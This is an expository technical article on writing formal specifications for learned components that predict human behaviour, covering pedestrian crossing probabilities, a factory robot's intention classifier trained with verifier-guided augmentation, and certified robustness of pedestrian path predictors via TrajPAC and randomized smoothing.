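# Writing formal specifications for learned components that predict human behaviour

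## What a specification requires, and why human reactions are hard to specify

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a program or machine must do, precise enough that someone can either prove that the program or machine meets it or find a case where it doesn't. Formal verification is the search for that proof or counterexample. Hardware and software engineers have used it for decades, and researchers are now trying to extend it to components learned from data. Some of these components take a description of a situation and predict a person's behaviour or preferences, such as whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb, what a factory worker will do next, or which of two answers a user will prefer. It is unclear what a correct output would be, because the same person in the same situation may act differently on different days.

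### System, environment and property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system S, a model of its environment E, and a property Φ. The verifier checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. If it does not, the verifier usually returns a counterexample, an execution in which Φ fails. In the classic successes, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent, the boundary between S and E is well defined. The engineer can let the environment do anything within a few constraints, and the proof then covers even environments that never occur.

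A sorting program can be specified completely. For every list x, the output f(x) must contain the same elements as x, and no element may be greater than the next. For a list of numbers, exactly one output meets this specification. Anyone can check an output without knowing how the program works, and a single wrong output shows that the program is defective. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore treat neural networks that sort as a case where ordinary program specifications still apply in full. Even then, as *tl;dr* (2024) points out, a proof establishes only that the code agrees with the specification, not that the specification captures what the client wanted.

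The specification, Φ, is hard to write for learned components. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry ask what it could be for the module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. One of their five challenges for the field is to find an effective way to specify the desired and undesired properties of systems with learned parts. They add that a component whose job resembles a Turing test may be very difficult to specify, or may have no formal specification at all. Machine-learning practice has adjusted to this. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts software engineers, who call an output that violates the specification a bug, with machine-learning engineers, who expect some wrong predictions and report what proportion are wrong.

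Predicting people's behaviour poses a difficulty that recognising people does not. A photograph either shows a human or it doesn't, even if nobody can write down a formula for deciding which. "Crosses within three seconds" is easier to define, but the situation does not determine whether it happens. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives the usual definition of a correct model, f(x) = g(x) for every input x, where g is the true function from inputs to required responses. No such g exists for people who sometimes cross and sometimes wait. Each situation x has only a reaction distribution, the probabilities of the different things people would do in it, and nobody observes this distribution. The data contain a recorded outcome, the one reaction that happened, which is a single draw from the distribution.

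Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, found this problem in all the real-world datasets of walking paths that they reviewed. A forecast that a pedestrian will walk towards a parked car may be plausible and still count as an error because the pedestrian went elsewhere that day. The researchers rebuilt real scenes in a driving simulator and had human annotators continue the same past in different ways, which gave 127 scenarios with an average of 5.9 futures each. These futures are plausible, but their frequencies don't give a reaction distribution, because the researchers chose the destinations and so influenced how often each one occurs.

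### A pedestrian at a kerb

Suppose a pedestrian stands at a kerb while a car approaches, and that people in this situation cross within three seconds 30% of the time (an invented figure). What could we require of a predictor?

One candidate specification is "output what the person does". A predictor that always outputs "waits" is right 70% of the time. Randomising doesn't help, because a predictor that outputs "crosses" with probability q is right with probability 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is highest at q = 0. Imitating the human frequency, with q = 0.3, lowers this to 58%. More data or a larger network cannot raise accuracy above 70% while the input stays the same. A specification in the style of the sorting program is much harder to meet, because it requires success in every case. The chance that "waits" is right ten times running is 0.7¹⁰, under 3%.

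The other candidate is "output the probability". Now a correct output exists, namely 0.3, but no single crossing can refute it. If the pedestrian crosses, something happened that had a probability of 0.3; if not, something that had a probability of 0.7. Only forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 are open to refutation by one event. One event does carry a little evidence. A crossing is twice as probable under a forecast of 0.6 as under 0.3, while a wait is 1.75 times as probable under 0.3 as under 0.6. To get further we need many observations, and the standard formula for a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.05 gives their number:

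n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 323

An interval of plus or minus 0.01 requires 25 times as many observations. Both figures assume that the observations are independent and that the probability is the same for each.

Laboratory data show how demanding this is. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2024) uses data from an experiment in which 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets each faced 14 different car approaches once. Twenty observations per situation are enough to estimate a share near 30% to within about 20 percentage points. The experimenters deliberately kept repetitions low because people adapt, and someone who has crossed in front of the same simulated car 322 times no longer behaves like the pedestrians we want to measure.

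*Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration* (Markkula, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses more data. Sixty people each faced 24 combinations of car speed, time gap and whether the car yielded, six times each, and the analysis used 7,200 of these trials. The design gives about 360 observations for each situation with constant-speed cars. That number would seem sufficient if the observations were independent, but each person contributed six of them. If each person always did the same thing in a given situation, 360 trials would carry no more information than 60, and the interval would widen to about 0.12 either way.

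### Which situations count as the same

The 323 observations have to be of "the same" situation, but no two moments at a kerb are identical, so somebody must choose which features matter. One is the car's time to arrival, since people accept a gap more readily when the car is further off in time. Time to arrival isn't enough on its own, because Wang and colleagues review evidence that at equal arrival times people are more likely to cross in front of the faster car, which is further away. Two of the cars in their data were 4.58 seconds away, one travelling at 6.94 metres per second from 31.81 metres and the other at 13.89 metres per second from 63.61 metres. If 20% of people crossed in front of the slow car and 40% in front of the fast one, and both cars were equally common, a predicted crossing probability of 0.3 would be exactly right for "a car 4.58 seconds away" but wrong by 0.1 for each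 of the two cars.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses life insurance to illustrate what philosophers call the reference class problem. Alice belongs to many groups at once, by age, blood pressure, job and so on, and each group has its own death rate. Conditioning on everything we know about her leaves a group too small for statistics. At the kerb, ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 kinds of situation, and 323 observations of each would come to about 330,000. Philip Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes that the problem has no unambiguous solution, although people can often make and defend a reasonable choice. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) goes further and argues that every probability, even that of a fair die, depends on first deciding what to leave out of the description.

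The specification has to include the choice of features, because a requirement such as "The forecast must lie within 0.05 of the true probability" is neither true nor false until someone has listed the inputs on which that probability depends. The specification also has to define the outcome. Pedestrians sometimes start to cross and then retreat to the kerb, as *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) notes in its review of crossing studies, and the specification's writer has to decide whether that counts as a crossing.

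A specification also needs to identify the people and streets it covers. A sorting property holds for all lists, but Wing (2021), in *Trustworthy AI*, argues that a property of a learned model cannot sensibly hold for all data distributions, because the model is only meant to work for some of them. She therefore writes the verification task as D, M ⊨ P, meaning that model M satisfies property P given explicit assumptions D about the data, including unseen data. She also warns that the assumptions about unseen data may be the same ones used to build the model, which would make it hard to justify trusting them.

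### Chance in the person and ignorance in the model

A forecast of 0.3 may reflect real variation in what people do, or a missing fact that would have determined the outcome. Machine-learning researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) reports the usual definitions, in which aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible and additional information could reduce epistemic uncertainty.

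One recorded outcome per person is not enough to distinguish chance in each person's behaviour from fixed differences between people. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a one-half probability of rain with a world in which God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so that each day's probability is 0 or 1. The weather records would look the same in both. Similarly, every pedestrian at a kerb might cross with probability 0.3 on each occasion, or 30% of pedestrians might always cross and the rest never. Observing each person twice would help distinguish these cases, because two decisions by the same person would differ 42% of the time in the first (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) and never in the second.

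People do change their answers when researchers repeat a question. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that a large majority of subjects did so even when the repetitions were consecutive and the subjects knew about them. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, replicated the core findings with choices between risky options. King and Jenke (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that about 25% of survey respondents answer a two-way question differently the second time, a rate that has not changed in 75 years. The same rate would arise if everyone gave their less usual answer about 15% of the time. None of these studies observed people at a kerb, and King and Jenke raise the possibility that flawed questions cause the changes in survey answers.

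The closest evidence from traffic is indirect. Markkula and colleagues built a mathematical model of road users and found that its best deterministic versions could not reproduce how pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a car that isn't yielding. The model did reproduce this behaviour when they added noise to the simulated pedestrian's perception of the car. This suggests that some of the variation arises inside the person, though the researchers grant that a quite different theory might fit as well.

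How much uncertainty counts as chance and how much as ignorance also depends on the inputs. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two classes of data points overlap when the model receives one feature and separate when it receives a second. Adding the second feature reduces the apparent chance but increases ignorance, because the larger input space has more regions without data. Adding camera data on where the pedestrian at the kerb was looking might have the same effect. For reasons like these, *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds the division into chance and ignorance contradictory, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to defining ignorance as whatever more information would remove.

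Writing specifications requires only a modest version of the distinction between chance and ignorance. Once the inputs are fixed, chance is the spread of people's reactions given those inputs, and ignorance is the gap between the forecast and the actual distribution of reactions. If gaze is not an input, for example, its effect counts as chance. A specification can sensibly require the gap to be small, but not the spread, because the spread is a fact about people.

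### Four kinds of requirement

Since there is no g to compare with, specifications for predictors ask for something else. Four kinds of requirement are common.

- Robustness: for every input within a given distance ε of a chosen input x, the output must stay within a set bound, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ. The certified radius is the distance for which someone has shown this to hold. No people enter into it; in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) the network is the system and an adversary who alters its inputs is the environment. A predictor that outputs 0.9 at every kerb passes.
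- A limit on a probability: some event must have at most, or at least, a stated probability. For example, the probability that a pedestrian steps out when the car is less than two seconds away must not exceed 1%. The proof uses a probabilistic model of the person and carries over to real people only as far as that model fits them.
- Coverage: the predictor outputs a prediction set, such as a disc around a predicted position, and the set must contain the real outcome in, say, 90% of cases. Marginal coverage is the share over all situations together, conditional coverage the share within one kind of situation or one group of people. At our kerb the set {waits} reaches only 70%, so a 90% requirement forces the set {waits, crosses}, which is always right and of no use.
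- Calibration: stated probabilities must agree with observed frequencies. Of 100 events with a forecast of 0.6, to take Höltgen's example, about 60 should occur. A forecast of 0.3 for everybody is calibrated whether all pedestrians waver or 30% of them always cross.

### The predictor and the whole system

A property of the predictor is one thing and a property of the car that uses it is another. The survey of neural-network specifications by Seshia and colleagues gives a rule for an automatic emergency brake:

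G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", so the formula requires the autonomous vehicle (AV) to stay more than Δ away from the objects around it whenever it is moving. The neural network that recognises those objects does not appear in the formula.

Either property can hold without the other. Suppose three in ten pedestrians at our kerb step out, and the predictor outputs exactly 0.3. The predictor is perfect, but a car that brakes only for forecasts above 0.5 never brakes for these pedestrians. A car that slows to walking pace at every occupied kerb may keep its distance from pedestrians even if its predictor outputs random numbers. Some prediction errors also matter more than others. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) shows two misclassified images from tests of an emergency brake, one of no concern and the other a real hazard.

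Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry therefore recommend specifying the whole system without specifying the learned component exactly. The pedestrians still have to be modelled, because they are now part of the environment E. If E lets them move in any way, the verifier can always find a case where one leaps in front of the car. Seshia and colleagues expect such models to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. If E instead contains a model of people learned from data, the proof is only as reliable as that model. The researchers ask for guarantees of the model's accuracy, which are again requirements on a predictor of human behaviour.

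## A factory robot's intention classifier and the limits of local robustness

A robot arm that shares a workbench with a person can plan better if it can recognize what the person's hands are doing. In 2021 Ruixuan Liu and Changliu Liu, of the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a small neural network to do this. Their training method, iterative adversarial data augmentation (IADA), uses a formal verifier to find motions the network may misclassify and a human expert to label them.

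In *Data-Efficient Behavior Prediction for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ruixuan Liu (2021) describes the data, for which three people sat at a desk and each built five LEGO objects three times while a camera recorded their arms about 30 times a second. The classifier receives the last ten positions of both wrists, or 60 numbers covering about 0.3 seconds. It outputs one of four labels: assembling (joining two pieces), reaching (moving a hand towards a piece), retrieving (bringing the piece back) or abnormal. The network has one hidden layer of 32 neurons.

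### Should the label hold around every trajectory?

For a classifier, the usual robustness specification requires the label to stay the same near a chosen input x₀:

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x₀)

The symbol ∞ means that distance is the largest change in any one of the 60 numbers, so each coordinate may change by up to ε independently of the others. The specification makes sense as protection against sensor noise, since a small error in locating a wrist shouldn't change the prediction from "reaching" to "assembling". A predictor that outputs a whole path needs a bound on how far the path may shift instead.

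In the 2023 slides *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, Changliu Liu asks, "Should the model be Lp robust to every human trajectory?" Lp is the family of distance measures that includes this one.

If two recorded motions have different labels and differ by at most 2ε in every coordinate, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at both. The motion halfway between them is within ε of each, so the specification requires it to have both labels. Such pairs are likely whenever a worker switches from one operation to the next. The ten-position window advances one frame at a time, so the last "assembling" window and the first "reaching" window differ only by how far the hands travel in a thirtieth of a second. The experiments used ε = 0.05. If the coordinates are in metres, a wrist would have to move faster than 3 metres per second to put the two windows more than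 2ε apart.

If we extended the requirement to every possible motion, only a classifier that gives every motion the same label would pass. We could blend a recorded reach into a recorded assembling motion in steps smaller than ε, and the label would have to stay the same at each step.

### True and false adversaries

In this work, an adversary is a motion that lies within ε of a recorded motion but gets a different label from the network. Ruixuan Liu distinguishes two kinds. In a true adversary, the perturbed motion keeps its original meaning, so the new label is a mistake. In a false adversary, the meaning has changed, so dropping the old label is correct, although the new one may also be wrong, since there are four possible labels. The robustness specification treats both kinds as violations.

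A small perturbation can change the meaning of a motion. For example, a hand may be almost still while it joins two pieces. A perturbation could shift its first position by 0.05 to the left and its last by 0.05 to the right, and space the others evenly between them. If the units are metres, the hand would then travel 10 centimetres in 0.3 seconds, which looks like a reach. In one of the thesis's examples, the perturbation added vertical movement to an assembling motion, and the expert relabelled it as reaching.

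The researchers also tested IADA on images of handwritten digits, where changing a few pixels rarely turns one digit into another. A much larger share of the adversaries that the verifier found in those tests were true ones.

### The training method

IADA starts with ordinary training on the recorded motions and then repeats the following steps.

1. For a motion x₀ in the training data, the verifier looks for the nearest motion x′ that has a different label, up to the distance ε. It translates the network into a set of linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and solves the problem exactly. If no such x′ exists, the robustness specification holds at x₀. If the nearest one is at distance δ, the specification holds for every distance smaller than δ.
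2. A scheduler decides whether to show x′ to the expert. It does so if δ exceeds a set threshold, or if a group of other networks agrees that x′ is a meaningful motion.
3. If the expert gives x′ a label, it joins the permanent training data, and later searches can start from it.
4. If the scheduler skips the expert, or the expert can't decide, x′ keeps the label of x₀ and goes into a temporary set, which the program empties before the next round of verification.
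5. The network trains on both sets.

The verifier is therefore mainly a search tool. According to Changliu Liu's slides, the method aims to place the boundaries between labels correctly rather than to make the network robust at every data point. True adversaries push a boundary away from a recorded motion, and false adversaries keep it in place. Ruixuan Liu expects the learned boundary to converge to the true one but leaves the proof to future work.

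### What the accuracies show

The researchers used only three of the 45 recordings for the intention classifier. They trained it on one person's first two attempts at one object and tested it on the third. Recordings lasted between 30 and 90 seconds, so the test covers at most 90 seconds of one person's work.

The slides compare IADA with ordinary training and with ILP, a form of adversarial training that keeps the old label for every adversary. The thesis gives the same figures as the slides for IADA and ordinary training, but replaces ILP with COAP, which trains a network to keep the same label for every point within ε of each example. The table combines the two comparisons. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

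| Epochs | Ordinary training | ILP | COAP | IADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.99% | 82.53% | 77.94% | 82.53% |
| 1,000 | 85.92% | 81.99% | 77.95% | 85.48% |
| 2,000 | 85.26% | 84.06% | 81.66% | 88.75% |
| 3,000 | 82.97% | 82.31% | 83.95% | 89.52% |
| 4,000 | 82.86% | 68.56% | 83.95% | 90.83% |
| 5,000 | 81.55% | 58.52% | 83.95% | 92.03% |

The slides attribute the collapse of ILP to wrong labels, because the nearest adversary to a motion close to a boundary may really belong to the other class. That explanation fits the argument about false adversaries, but enforcing the old label doesn't always ruin a classifier, since COAP also does this and ended 2.4 points above ordinary training.

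IADA's advantage also depends on which result of ordinary training it is compared with. The advantage is 10.5 points after 5,000 epochs, but by then ordinary training had overfitted, meaning it had adapted to peculiarities of the training data. The advantage is 6.1 points over ordinary training's best result, which came at 1,000 epochs.

IADA also received extra examples labelled by an expert, and the other methods didn't. In a simpler experiment, with points in a plane, the researchers controlled for this by giving the other methods the same number of extra points, chosen at random. Starting from 500 points, the extra data raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 97.78% to 98.99% and that of COAP from 97.31% to 99.39%, compared with 99.51% for IADA. Most of the gain there came from having more labelled data. The thesis has no such control for the wrist motions, so we can't tell how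 much of the 92.03% is due to the verifier's choice of examples. IADA also took around 100 times as long as the other methods on this task.

### Robust and wrong

The thesis uses the distance δ to the nearest adversary as a measure of confidence in a prediction. It assumes Gaussian sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.0167, a third of ε, and defines confidence as the probability that the noise is smaller than δ. When δ = 0.05, the confidence is 99.7%.

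That figure is right for one coordinate, but the robustness result applies only if all 60 stay within δ. If the errors are independent, the probability that they all do is 0.9973⁶⁰, or about 85%. The label might also stay the same under larger errors, so 85% is a lower limit on the probability that it doesn't change.

Neither number is the probability that the label is correct. COAP produced high confidence for both right and wrong predictions, because it enlarges the distance to the nearest adversarial example whether or not the label is correct. With IADA, the wrong predictions tended to have lower confidence. A certified radius shows how much measurement error a label can withstand, and it can be large even when the label is wrong.

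### When the expert doesn't know

IADA relies on the expert to know the true label, which is a problem for assembling and reaching because nobody has defined the boundary between them. The problem did not arise in the experiment with points in a plane, because the researchers had drawn the regions themselves and the computer supplied the labels.

Ruixuan Liu acknowledges that labelling is subjective and that the motions can confuse experts too. The thesis shows three perturbed motions, originally labelled as one reach and two retrievals, which the expert marked "N/A". Under step 4, the network then trains for a while on the old labels, even though the expert didn't assign them. For another motion, the expert's label is retrieving in the caption but reaching in the text. This is probably a slip, but a reader can't look up the right label to check.

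Some of the confusion comes from the display, which projects a three-dimensional path onto a flat image and so loses depth. Ruixuan Liu proposes better visualisations, such as a synthetic video of each motion, but these would not help if the motion itself fits several intentions. A worker whose hand lifts off the pieces may be starting a reach or changing grip, and may not have decided which.

When a motion was recorded, we can watch the rest of the video to see what the worker did. The verifier constructs motions that nobody ever performed, so the expert can only estimate what people who move like that usually intend.

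Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of workers who make a particular motion are reaching and 40% are assembling. "Reaching" is the best single label, but the training data would record it as certain, and later searches would start from it. Asking ten experts and storing their votes would preserve some of the uncertainty, but a six-to-four vote measures expert opinion, not how often workers have each intention. Ruixuan Liu suggests letting experts create new labels, which would at least allow them to add "undecided".

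The 92.03% accuracy shows that the expert's labels helped the network classify one person's real motions. It isn't a direct test of the labels, and moments when that person was undecided also have a single label in the test data.

### Choosing perturbations that keep the meaning

The expert would have less to decide if the specification allowed only perturbations that leave the meaning unchanged. For some kinds of input, engineers can write these down. Changliu Liu's slides suggest that a vision system should be robust to camera movement and changes in lighting rather than to arbitrary changes in pixels. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives a formula that connects the camera's position to the value of each pixel. It uses the formula to verify networks, including one that classifies runways, where the correct label stays the same when the camera moves.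 There is no comparable formula for all the ways a hand can move while the person's intention stays the same.

Researchers who study attacks on action-recognition systems have looked for perturbations that at least look like human movement. *Bones of Contention* (2025) keeps bone lengths constant and requires successive frames to be consistent. In *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (2026), Chang, Zhou and colleagues argue that closeness to a recorded motion is the wrong criterion, because natural motions are sparse and most of their near neighbours are not natural. They use a generative model trained on real motions to steer each change towards movements that people make. They also measure naturalness by the fourth derivative of joint position over time, reasoning that muscles produce smooth motion. On a dataset of 100 movement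 styles, their method fooled four classifiers every time. Its average score on this measure, where lower is better, was 16, compared with 111 for an earlier method designed for skeleton data.

Restrictions like these would spare the expert many impossible motions, such as a wrist that jumps back and forth between frames. They would not remove false adversaries, because a reach is as natural as an assembling motion. The method of Chang and colleagues may even produce false adversaries, since it picks another label at random and moves the motion towards examples of that label. Their quality measures test whether the result looks natural, not whether it is still the same action.

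Another approach is to let the label change where the classifier is unsure. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proposes a specification that covers all pairs of inputs x and x′, not only those near recorded examples. If the two inputs are within ε of each other, and the network's confidence (the probability it assigns to its chosen label) exceeds a threshold for both, they must have the same label. The paper's verification tool handles networks with 500 neurons, where the previous tool handled 15, and was tested on a network that recognises human activities from wearable devices.

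This specification avoids the contradiction that arises when a worker switches operations. The classifier can go from a confident "assembling" to a confident "reaching" as long as it passes through a stretch of low confidence in which the motion changes by more than ε. If ε is 5 centimetres and the hand moves at half a metre per second, that stretch lasts at least a tenth of a second, during which the robot could slow down or wait.

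A network that is never confident also satisfies the specification, as does one that is confidently wrong about a whole region of motions. The specification requires some uncertainty between the labels, but that uncertainty need not occur on the motions for which workers' intentions vary.

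## Pedestrian path predictors with certified robustness

A path predictor takes the last few seconds of a pedestrian's movement, usually with the movements of people nearby, and forecasts the pedestrian's position at each step of the next few seconds. Because it outputs positions rather than a label, almost any change in the input shifts the forecast a little. A robustness specification therefore has to state how far the predicted path may move, and from what reference.

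Most newer predictors randomly output a different path each time they run on the same input, so that many runs together represent the different things the pedestrian may do. The specification therefore also has to state whether it covers every path the predictor might output or only some of them.

### Label robustness and pure robustness

The usual distance between two paths is the average displacement error (ADE), which averages the gap between them over the T time steps:

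ADE(Y, Y′) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖yₜ − y′ₜ‖

The final displacement error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions at the last step. In two common benchmarks, ETH/UCY and the Stanford Drone Dataset, the predictor receives 8 positions, 0.4 seconds apart, and forecasts the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. If a forecast has the right direction but is 0.5 metres per second too fast, the distance grows by 0.2 metres per step. The average displacement error (ADE) is then 1.3 metres and the final displacement error is 2.4 metres.

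In *TrajPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave what they believe are the first formal definitions of robustness for path predictors. Earlier work on attacks had left it unclear whether the forecast from a perturbed input should stay close to the path the person took or to the forecast from the unperturbed input, so they defined robustness for each case. A perturbation may move each coordinate of each past position of the pedestrian and N neighbours by up to r. Let g(X) be the set of paths that the predictor can output for input X, let X̂ be the recorded input, and let s be the largest distance allowed.

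- Label robustness: for every perturbed input X and every path Y in g(X), ADE(Y, Y_f) ≤ s, where Y_f is the recorded outcome.
- Pure robustness: for every perturbed input X and every path Y in g(X), some path Ŷ in g(X̂) satisfies ADE(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s.

Label robustness requires a forecast to be both accurate and stable, while pure robustness requires only stability. A forecast that is 3 metres off therefore fails a 1-metre limit on label robustness even when the input is undisturbed.

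### Sampling and a linear fit

The verifier in the LEGO experiment could find the exact nearest adversary because the network had only 32 hidden neurons. Path predictors are too large for that, and their outputs are random. Zhang and colleagues' tool, TrajPAC, only needs to run the predictor many times. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The test for label robustness has five steps.

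1. The tool draws K perturbed inputs uniformly at random from the region that r allows and runs the predictor on each.
2. It computes the ADE between each output and the recorded outcome.
3. It fits a linear function of the input coordinates to these distances. The fit makes λ, the largest gap between the function and any sampled distance, as small as possible.
4. It finds the highest value of the linear function in the whole region, by moving each coordinate to whichever limit raises the function, and adds λ.
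5. If the sum is below s, the verdict is "yes". If not, the tool looks for a perturbed input that really breaks the limit, among the samples and at the point where the linear function peaks. The verdict is "no" if it finds one and "unknown" otherwise.

For pure robustness, step 2 measures the distance from a randomly drawn output for the undisturbed input.

At points outside the sample, the true distance may differ from the linear function by more than λ. A theorem about optimisation with randomly sampled constraints limits how often this happens. With confidence at least 1 − η, the share of exceptions is at most ε, provided that

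K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 2T(N + 1) + 1)

Here T is the number of past steps, so 2T(N + 1) is the number of input coordinates. Let ε = η = 0.01 and T = 8. For a lone pedestrian, the right-hand side is 200 × (4.605 + 16 + 1) = 4,321.03, so 4,322 samples are needed. With four neighbours, the number of coordinates rises from 16 to 80 and the number of samples to 17,122. Increasing the confidence by lowering η from 0.01 to 0.000001 adds only about 1,840 samples.

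To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers did the fitting in two rounds. The first identified the most important coordinates, and the second refitted only their coefficients, using fresh samples. For most predictors, the second round used 12,000 samples, which is enough for 54 coefficients by the corresponding formula. One predictor, MID, takes about 20 hours for 10,000 runs, so its second round used 3,000 samples, enough for nine coefficients.

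### Where the remaining 1% lies

The permitted 1% of exceptions is measured over perturbations drawn uniformly at random and the predictor's own random choices, not over pedestrians or the errors a real camera makes. An adversary would search for the exceptions deliberately instead of drawing perturbations at random.

Perturbations that cause failure can be rare in the sample and still easy to describe. Suppose the predictor fails whenever all 16 coordinates of a lone pedestrian shift in the harmful direction. Such perturbations fill 1/2¹⁶ of the region, or about 0.0015%, so the verdict can be "yes" even if the predictor fails on all of them. The linear fit offers some protection because it extrapolates into that corner, but the predictor is not guaranteed to follow the fit there.

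Zhang and colleagues also attacked two of the predictors with projected gradient descent, which follows the network's gradients towards larger errors. The attack found no counterexample in any case where TrajPAC's verdict was "yes". This is weak reassurance, because the attack exceeded the limit in only six of the 17 cases where TrajPAC found that the same two predictors violated label robustness.

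### The verdicts

The main tests used four predictors and 15 recorded paths, three from each of the five ETH/UCY scenes. Each coordinate could move by up to 0.03 metres. The limit was 1 metre for label robustness and 0.5 metres for pure robustness. Instead of plain ADE, the tests used best-of-20 ADE, in which the predictor outputs 20 paths and only the closest one counts. The table gives the number of "yes", "no" and "unknown" verdicts.

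| Predictor | Average error without perturbation | Label robustness (yes / no / unknown) | Pure robustness (yes / no / unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 m | 8 / 4 / 3 | 8 / 1 / 6 |
| MemoNet | 0.40 m | 11 / 2 / 2 | 14 / 0 / 1 |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 m | 1 / 13 / 1 | 6 / 3 / 6 |
| MID | 0.30 m | 5 / 8 / 2 | 13 / 1 / 1 |
| All four | | 25 / 27 / 8 | 41 / 5 / 14 |

For some of the "unknown" verdicts, the computed bound only just exceeded the limit. On one path, Trajectron++'s bound was 1.01 metres against a limit of 1 metre, although the largest error in the sample was 0.86 metres. Larger perturbations soon changed the verdicts. On the same path, MemoNet's bound rose from 0.98 metres for shifts of 0.03 metres to 1.49 metres for shifts of 0.1 metres, and at the larger size the tool found a real violation.

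The most accurate predictor, MID, failed label robustness on eight paths despite 13 passes for pure robustness. Best-of-20 scoring explains the difference. MID's error of 0.3 metres is the distance from the recorded outcome to the closest of its 20 undisturbed paths. Pure robustness only requires a disturbed path to be within 0.5 metres of some undisturbed path, which may be one of the other 19. The two distances therefore can't be added to guarantee that the disturbed forecast is within 0.8 metres of the recorded outcome.

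### Randomized smoothing

Another technique allows no exceptions within the certified radius, but it certifies a modified predictor. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved its standard guarantee for classifiers. Take any classifier f, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input x, and record the label. After many repetitions, output the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier g. If there are two labels and f gives noisy copies of x the label A with probability p > ½, then g outputs A for every input closer to x than

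R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

In the proof, a perturbation δ moves x and the cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers with the same p, the share of A falls furthest for one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least this share, so the guarantee requires no knowledge of how f works.

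The guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including one that an adversary chooses. The size of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a larger change in one coordinate leaves less room for changes in the others, whereas TrajPAC lets each coordinate move by the full r. The original f has no such guarantee and may change its label after a tiny perturbation. No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples and accept a small chance of error.

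### Bounds around a smoothed path

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) applies smoothing to pedestrian paths. The method runs the predictor on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the median of each output coordinate, since paths have no labels from which to pick the most common. If the input is then perturbed by an amount R, the new median must lie between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the original outputs, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2 metres, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. Doubling σ brings them to the 40th and 60th, which generally tightens the bounds, but the added noise makes the forecasts worse.

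To limit this loss, the researchers trained a denoiser to clean each noisy copy before it reaches the predictor. At a final error of 1.2 metres, the denoiser reduced the average half-diagonal of the box around the last position from 1.20 to 0.78 metres.

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly. For EqMotion, the most accurate of the four predictors tested, the final error rose from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. But the bounds were wide. On average, their farthest point was 2.07 metres from the recorded final position, and in 57% of cases at least one other pedestrian was inside them. In a crowd, a planner that kept a robot out of the whole box would often leave it no room to move.

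On a subset of the data, an attack with the same 0.1-metre budget raised the original EqMotion's final error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The certified worst case for the smoothed version was 1.87 metres. Smoothing therefore provided a limit that the original model lacked, but these figures don't show that it reduced the worst-case error.

Bahari and colleagues object that TrajPAC is only probabilistic, but their own bounds are exact only if the percentiles are exact. In a sample of 100 outputs, the share below the true 69th percentile has a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The algorithm in the supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* does not account for this sampling error.

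### A radius for staying near the recorded outcome

*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing to certify that a predictor's output stays close to the recorded outcome. It turns the forecast into a yes-or-no question so that the formula for R applies. A noisy copy of the input counts as safe if the predictor's output for it lies within s of the recorded outcome, and p is the probability that a copy is safe. One version, "Robustness for all possible predictions", builds on label robustness and requires every output to be within s. The other, "Robustness for the optimal prediction", requires only the closest of 20 outputs to be within s.

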